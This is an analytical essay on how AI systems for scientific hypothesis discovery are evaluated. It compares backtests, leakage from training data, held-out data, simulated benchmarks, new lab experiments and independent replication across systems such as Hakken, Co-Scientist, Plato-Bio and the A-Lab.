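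Whether 18% is good depends on how often random predictions come true. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) measured such base rates for questions about the atmospheres of planets outside the solar system. Four methods each generated 125 questions from papers published by the end of 2020. A language model then judged whether papers from 2021 to 2026 had answered each question and whether they had refuted the claim behind it.

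| How the questions arose | Answered | Claim refuted |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed template applied to random papers | 11% | 0% |
| A language model reading a sample of abstracts | 15% | 0% |
| A fixed template applied to pairs of conflicting findings | 25% | 2% |
| A language model applied to the same pairs | 39% | 13% |

The random template is a question about whether a paper's main result holds up. Questions based on conflicts between papers did significantly better than this template, but those from the language model reading abstracts did not. In a typical conflict, one paper reports a substance in a planet's atmosphere and another fails to find it.

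At the random rate of 11%, about seven of 60 questions would succeed, and the chance of 11 or more succeeding would be about 6%. These figures are only a rough guide to Sibyl's result, because the fields differ and Sibyl's test required the later finding to go in the predicted direction. A fair comparison would test Sibyl against random pairs of claims and against an astronomer, using the same papers and the same cutoff.

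The rates also depend heavily on the judge. When Mao paired questions with papers retrieved for other questions, the judge still found relevant follow-up work for 20% of them, compared with 74% for the correct pairs. Two human annotators agreed little when they labelled the outcomes of 90 questions (Cohen's kappa 0.17). Mao therefore trusts comparisons between methods more than any single percentage. Under all three judges tested, a language model answered more questions when it started from conflicts.

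A developer can also get a base rate by shuffling a system's scores. In *Hakken*, Besold, Akujuobi and colleagues (2026) describe a Sony AI system that predicts relationships between biomedical concepts, such as two genes. They trained it on literature up to 1990, 2000 or 2010 and measured what share of the relationships first reported over the next ten years it had predicted. When they randomly reassigned its scores, it still predicted about 24% of these relationships in the early years. The real scores did substantially better, but without this comparison a reader might have credited the system with that 24% too.

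Besold and colleagues point out that backtests can't properly count false predictions. If no paper reports a predicted relationship, the relationship may be false, or nobody may have looked for it yet. Backtests are also subject to publication bias, since experiments that find no effect are less likely to be published.

### How later knowledge leaks into a backtest

A backtest is fair only if nothing from after the cutoff reaches the system. In four of Sibyl's 11 confirmed predictions, the part meant to describe earlier knowledge included later papers. Without those four, the confirmation rate is 7 out of 56, or 12.5%.

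Cleaning the set of papers doesn't remove what a language model learned in training. The Claude models that wrote Sibyl's predictions were almost certainly trained on many papers from after 2015, so they could "predict" findings that were in their training data. Hakken has the same weakness, because its language component dates from 2024. Besold and colleagues consider leakage very unlikely, which seems optimistic for a test with a cutoff of 1990.

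Mao looked for signs of such memory by moving the cutoff. The study's model, GPT-4.1, had training data up to June 2024. If it were recalling answers, it should do worse on questions that only papers published after that date could answer. Later papers answered 14.7% of its questions when those papers fell within its training period and 16.0% when they did not. This suggests that memory contributed little to the score, though the second figure rests on only 50 questions. The model's questions were also broad, which gave it little chance to use specific memories, so a system that makes precise predictions could benefit much more from memory.

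An unpublished finding is a better defence because the model can't have read it. Researchers with unpublished experimental results asked Google's Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic-resistance genes, spread between species of bacteria. Gottweis and colleagues report that the system took two days to produce a top-ranked hypothesis that matched the unpublished finding that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses that infect bacteria. The model could still have read earlier work that pointed in the same direction, and the people who chose the question already knew the answer.

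The cleanest test is to write predictions before anyone knows the answers. On 17 August 2026, Mao fixed a set of 200 questions from four methods, to be scored against papers published from 2027 to 2030.

Leakage can also occur without a language model. *Plato-Bio* (Creadore, July 2026) describes a test based on Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. The program received a handful of records from before 1986. One connected Raynaud's syndrome with thick blood, and another reported that fish oil makes blood thinner. A controlled trial of fish oil for Raynaud's appeared in 1989.

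| Ranking method | Position of fish oil |
|---|---|
| How often the candidate appears | Third |
| Similarity of wording | Second |
| Separate papers that link both ends through a shared concept | First |
| A weighted score that includes those links | First |

No language model took part, but Creadore knew the answer when selecting the records, summarising them and labelling their concepts by hand. Two of the other candidates were drugs that the records already described as treatments for Raynaud's, so the weighted score penalised them for not being new. Creadore states that one historical case measures ranking in hindsight and does not measure how often the method would find something new.

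Plato-Bio's several gates have the same measurement problem. Before publication, a program checks that references are present and that enough of them pass validation. Creadore describes the threshold as a policy setting, not an estimate of accuracy. Other checks look for missing files and unsupported numbers, but they don't rerun the analyses. The model that drafts the paper also acts as its reviewers. The software passed 931 of its own tests and skipped six, which shows only that the code behaves as intended. An earlier version recorded an unsupported-claim rate of 0%, the best possible score, whenever the file contained no list of claims.

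### Data that the system has not used

Held-out data are measurements that somebody sets aside before the system starts looking for hypotheses. They avoid some of the problems with published papers, because the result doesn't depend on what scientists later chose to study. For the ZAP70 claim, a laboratory could measure cells from 24 donors, give the system the data from 12, record its hypothesis, and then test that hypothesis once on the data from the other 12. If the system uses the test result to revise its claim, the data from those 12 donors are no longer held out.

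It isn't always obvious whether data were held out. In a second test, Plato-Bio compared structures predicted by AlphaFold with experimental structures of 15 human proteins. For 11 of them, the parts predicted with confidence differed from the experimental structure by less than one ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre. But the experimental structures came from the Protein Data Bank, which was also used to train AlphaFold, so some of them were probably in its training data. The program also found 27 regions where a confident prediction disagreed with the experiment. Creadore keeps all of them as unvalidated hypotheses, since a mutation, a bound molecule or the conditions of the experiment could explain the difference.

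Held-out samples from the same laboratory can show that a pattern arose by chance, but they are usually handled with the same instruments and procedures, so a faulty detector would affect the data from all 24 donors.

### Simulated worlds with planted mechanisms

In a simulation, the developer knows every cause because they put it there. *Searching for What Matters* (2026), published in October by researchers at Virginia Tech and Amazon, introduces OpenHypBench, a benchmark of 15 artificial datasets with 351 planted mechanisms. Each dataset has between one and ten million rows and 53 to 65 variables, whose names and typical values come from real data on subjects such as health and shopping.

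A system receives the data and one outcome, such as whether customers leave. It gets no information about how many mechanisms there are or which variables matter. A correct hypothesis might be that going more than 47 days without a purchase raises the chance of leaving by six percentage points. To test it, the evaluator changes that variable in the hidden simulation and measures the effect on the outcome. A hypothesis fails if it has the wrong direction, conditions or form, or if its effect size is off by more than 10%.

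*Precision* is the share of a system's distinct proposals that pass this test, and *recall* is the share of the planted mechanisms it finds.

| System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HypAgent, the researchers' own system | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Claude Code | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| AutoDiscovery | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| A language model that can't run code | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Subgroup analysis | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Even the best system, HypAgent, was wrong more often than right, and it missed about half the mechanisms. Of the 172 it missed, it overlooked the relevant variable in only 53. In 87 cases it got the form of the relationship wrong, for example by missing a threshold, and in 32 it got the effect size wrong. It would look much better if it were scored only on whether it named the right variables.

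HypAgent's combined score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose from 0.44 with 10,000 rows of data to 0.61 with ten million. But it fell from 0.61 to 0.45 when the number of variables doubled from 50 to 100, so searching more variables can cancel the benefit of more data.

The scores may still be too high. Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the planted mechanisms, and every system based on a language model used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models may produce similar explanations for why customers leave. The model without code couldn't test anything against the data but still recovered a third of the mechanisms, which is consistent with educated guessing. Rerunning the benchmark with meaningless variable names would show how much the names help.

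Of the tests described here, only simulations let people count everything a system missed. Simulations also separate causes from correlations, which is often impossible with ordinary held-out data. But the developer decides what a simulated world contains, while a real laboratory has contaminated samples, faulty instruments and causes that nobody thought to include.

### New experiments

A new experiment can give an answer that nobody knew and that was not in the model's training data. These experiments are expensive, so people usually test only a few hypotheses from a much longer list.

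| Test | Proposed | Tested | Who chose | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, first round | 30 top-ranked drugs | 5 | Oncologists | 3 |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, second round | A ranked list | 3 | Experts, from the top of the list | 1 |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | A ranked list | 3 | Experts | 2 |
| Hakken, ageing | 1,543,297 relationships | 3 | Biologists | 2 |

In the last row, biologists tested three hypotheses, about one in every 514,000. They chose them partly by what they found interesting, from a list that software had already filtered. If the three had been a random sample, two successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. Because they weren't, the result doesn't provide even that rough estimate for the other 1.5 million. The same applies to Co-Scientist's three successes out of five, which reflect both the system and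 the oncologists, who spent about three hours reviewing and selecting candidates.

Gottweis and colleagues tested each drug at different concentrations on leukaemia cells grown in dishes. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin reduced cell survival, while pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not. Binimetinib worked at very low concentrations in three of the four leukaemia cell lines. But in an earlier clinical trial, it did little by itself for patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. The system suggested using it earlier in the disease instead, which the cell experiments can't test.

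In the second round, the system had to propose drugs with no previous laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Only KIRA6 worked. The figures below are the concentrations that produced half the maximum effect, so a lower number means the cells were more sensitive.

| Cells | Concentration (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| Leukaemia line KG-1a | 10 |
| Leukaemia line NOMO-1 | 144 |
| Non-leukaemia control | 180 |
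| Leukaemia line HL-60 | 870 |
| Leukaemia line MOLM-13 | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control cells. But one of the leukaemia lines needed about five times as much drug as the control, and another about ten times as much. The results support a claim about KG-1a cells, and perhaps about leukaemias that resemble them, but not the general claim that KIRA6 selectively kills leukaemia cells. Since many substances are toxic in a dish, it would also help to know how many drugs picked at random, or by oncologists without the system, reduce survival in the same cells.

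Google DeepMind's *Uncovering repurposed medicines to fight liver fibrosis* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz, a geneticist at Stanford University, uses Co-Scientist to look for drugs to treat liver scarring. *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025) reports tests of 25 drugs on tiny liver-like tissues grown from human cells. As a useful comparison, the tests included three drugs already known to reduce scarring. All three did so, which shows that the test can detect an effective drug. Two drugs that Co-Scientist recommended also worked. The test took place outside the software, but it was not independent of the team because Peltz is also an author of the Co-Scientist paper.

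Sony's researchers sent Hakken's three hypotheses to a contract laboratory, which had less stake in the outcome. The first was that the gene TP53 affects the activity of another gene, BAMBI. When the laboratory raised levels of the TP53 protein, BAMBI activity rose in both the initial and the confirmatory experiment. This is good support for the hypothesis, but the hypothesis was loosely worded, since a fall in activity would also have counted as support.

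The second prediction was that RAF1, an enzyme, decreases the activity of the TNF gene. The laboratory added a drug that is supposed to inhibit RAF1, and TNF activity rose. This would support the prediction if the drug had inhibited RAF1, but the cells showed signs that it had activated RAF1 instead. If so, TNF activity rose with RAF1 activity, the opposite of the prediction. Besold and colleagues accurately say that the result confirms a "functional relationship", but they also count the prediction as confirmed, even though the experiment leaves the direction of the effect open.

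The third hypothesis linked the gene SOAT1 to STAT3, a protein that switches other genes on. The laboratory found no effect. Besold and colleagues report this failure alongside the successes and say it applies only to the experimental design they used.

Robin's main experiments were on dry macular degeneration, an eye disease that gradually destroys central vision. Robin proposed looking for drugs that help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris, and the leading candidate was ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug. The developers' own team ran the tests on cells, not on patients. Robin used o4-mini and Claude 3.7, according to Nature Asia, and both models are now old.

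Clinical Laboratory International quotes Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, who sees Robin and Co-Scientist as part of a shift towards "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step". Using AI in every step is efficient, but it can weaken the external test of a hypothesis. People ran Robin's experiments, but Robin's own agent, Finch, chose which cells to count, and the size of ripasudil's effect depended heavily on that choice.

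### The A-Lab's count of new materials

The A-Lab shows what can go wrong when an automated laboratory also interprets its results. In November 2023, a team centred on Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in Nature that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Computer models had predicted the compounds would be stable. Other models selected recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an X-ray instrument recorded a pattern from each product. Software then compared each pattern with the one expected for the target compound to determine whether the A-Lab had made it.

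Chemists led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton University and Robert Palgrave at University College London re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had not made any new materials. Many of the predicted compounds had different metals in fixed, separate positions, but in the real products the metals had probably mixed at random over the same positions. Chemists already knew many of those mixed compounds. The two arrangements can give very similar X-ray patterns, so the software could report a match with a new compound when the powder contained an old one. A correction to the original paper followed.

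The robots had done real experiments, and a complete log would have contained the same wrong identifications. Chemists outside the project could settle much of the dispute over what the patterns meant because they could inspect the patterns themselves. Li argues that a robotic laboratory's results can support the claim that it made a target according to stated criteria, but don't automatically show that the material is new. Someone should therefore check novelty separately, preferably a specialist who can also look for known compounds the software didn't consider.

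### Independent replication

In an independent replication, another team repeats the experiment with its own materials and analyses the results itself, which can expose errors shared by every repeat in the first laboratory. Gottweis and colleagues ran each leukaemia experiment three times, and Hakken's contract laboratory ran a second assay. Both steps make it less likely that the result was a one-off accident, but neither is an independent replication.

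Outside scientists can check a system's statements against existing data and papers, as they did for Kosmos. This is cheaper than running a new experiment, but it is a weaker test. Kosmos did worst on statements that combined data and papers, so those most need a new experiment.

A failed replication doesn't automatically refute a claim either. If a second laboratory switches off ZAP70 and finds no drop in interleukin-2, it may have used too few donors or stimulated the cells differently. If the fields of the original claim specified human T cells from blood, 24 hours and a drop of at least 20%, both teams can check whether the second experiment tested the same claim.

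### Writing the result back to the record

Once a result arrives, somebody has to decide how much more or less likely the hypothesis has become and what can now be claimed. Li treats these as separate steps because a successful test can make a hypothesis more believable without supporting its original wording. If the evidence is insufficient, the options are to collect more, weaken the claim, narrow the conditions under which it applies, or mark it as only a possibility.

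Here is how a laboratory might record two of Hakken's results:

| Field | RAF1 and TNF | SOAT1 and STAT3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prediction | RAF1 decreases TNF activity | SOAT1 affects how strongly STAT3 switches on other genes |
| Selection | One of three chosen from 1,543,297 | One of three chosen from 1,543,297 |
| Test | Add a RAF1 inhibitor | Stimulate SOAT1 by loading liver-derived cells with cholesterol particles |
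| Result | TNF rose, with signs that RAF1 was active | No change in STAT3 |
| Permitted claim | "This inhibitor raised TNF activity in these cells" | "This treatment did not change STAT3 in these cells" |
| Still open | Whether RAF1 raises or lowers TNF | Whether another way of changing SOAT1 would have an effect |

As in PROV, the new wording should be a later version that leaves the original prediction in place. Otherwise "RAF1 decreases TNF" could become "RAF1 affects TNF", and the prediction would look more successful than it was. Mao's files are frozen for this reason, so nobody can edit a released question, only issue a new version. Mao also separates the outcome of a question from the outcome of the claim behind it. For example, one question was whether a planet's atmosphere really had unusually little water. Later studies showed that the low figure came from the method of analysis,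 so the question succeeded even though the underlying claim failed.

The selection field matters for the same reason as a count of failed analyses. It should also name who chose and on what grounds.

Failed tests deserve as detailed a report as successful ones, including the dose, the cells, the number of repeats and the smallest effect the test could have detected. Gottweis and colleagues list a lack of access to negative results among Co-Scientist's limitations. A system with access only to published successes may propose SOAT1 and STAT3 again, and another laboratory may pay to repeat the experiment.
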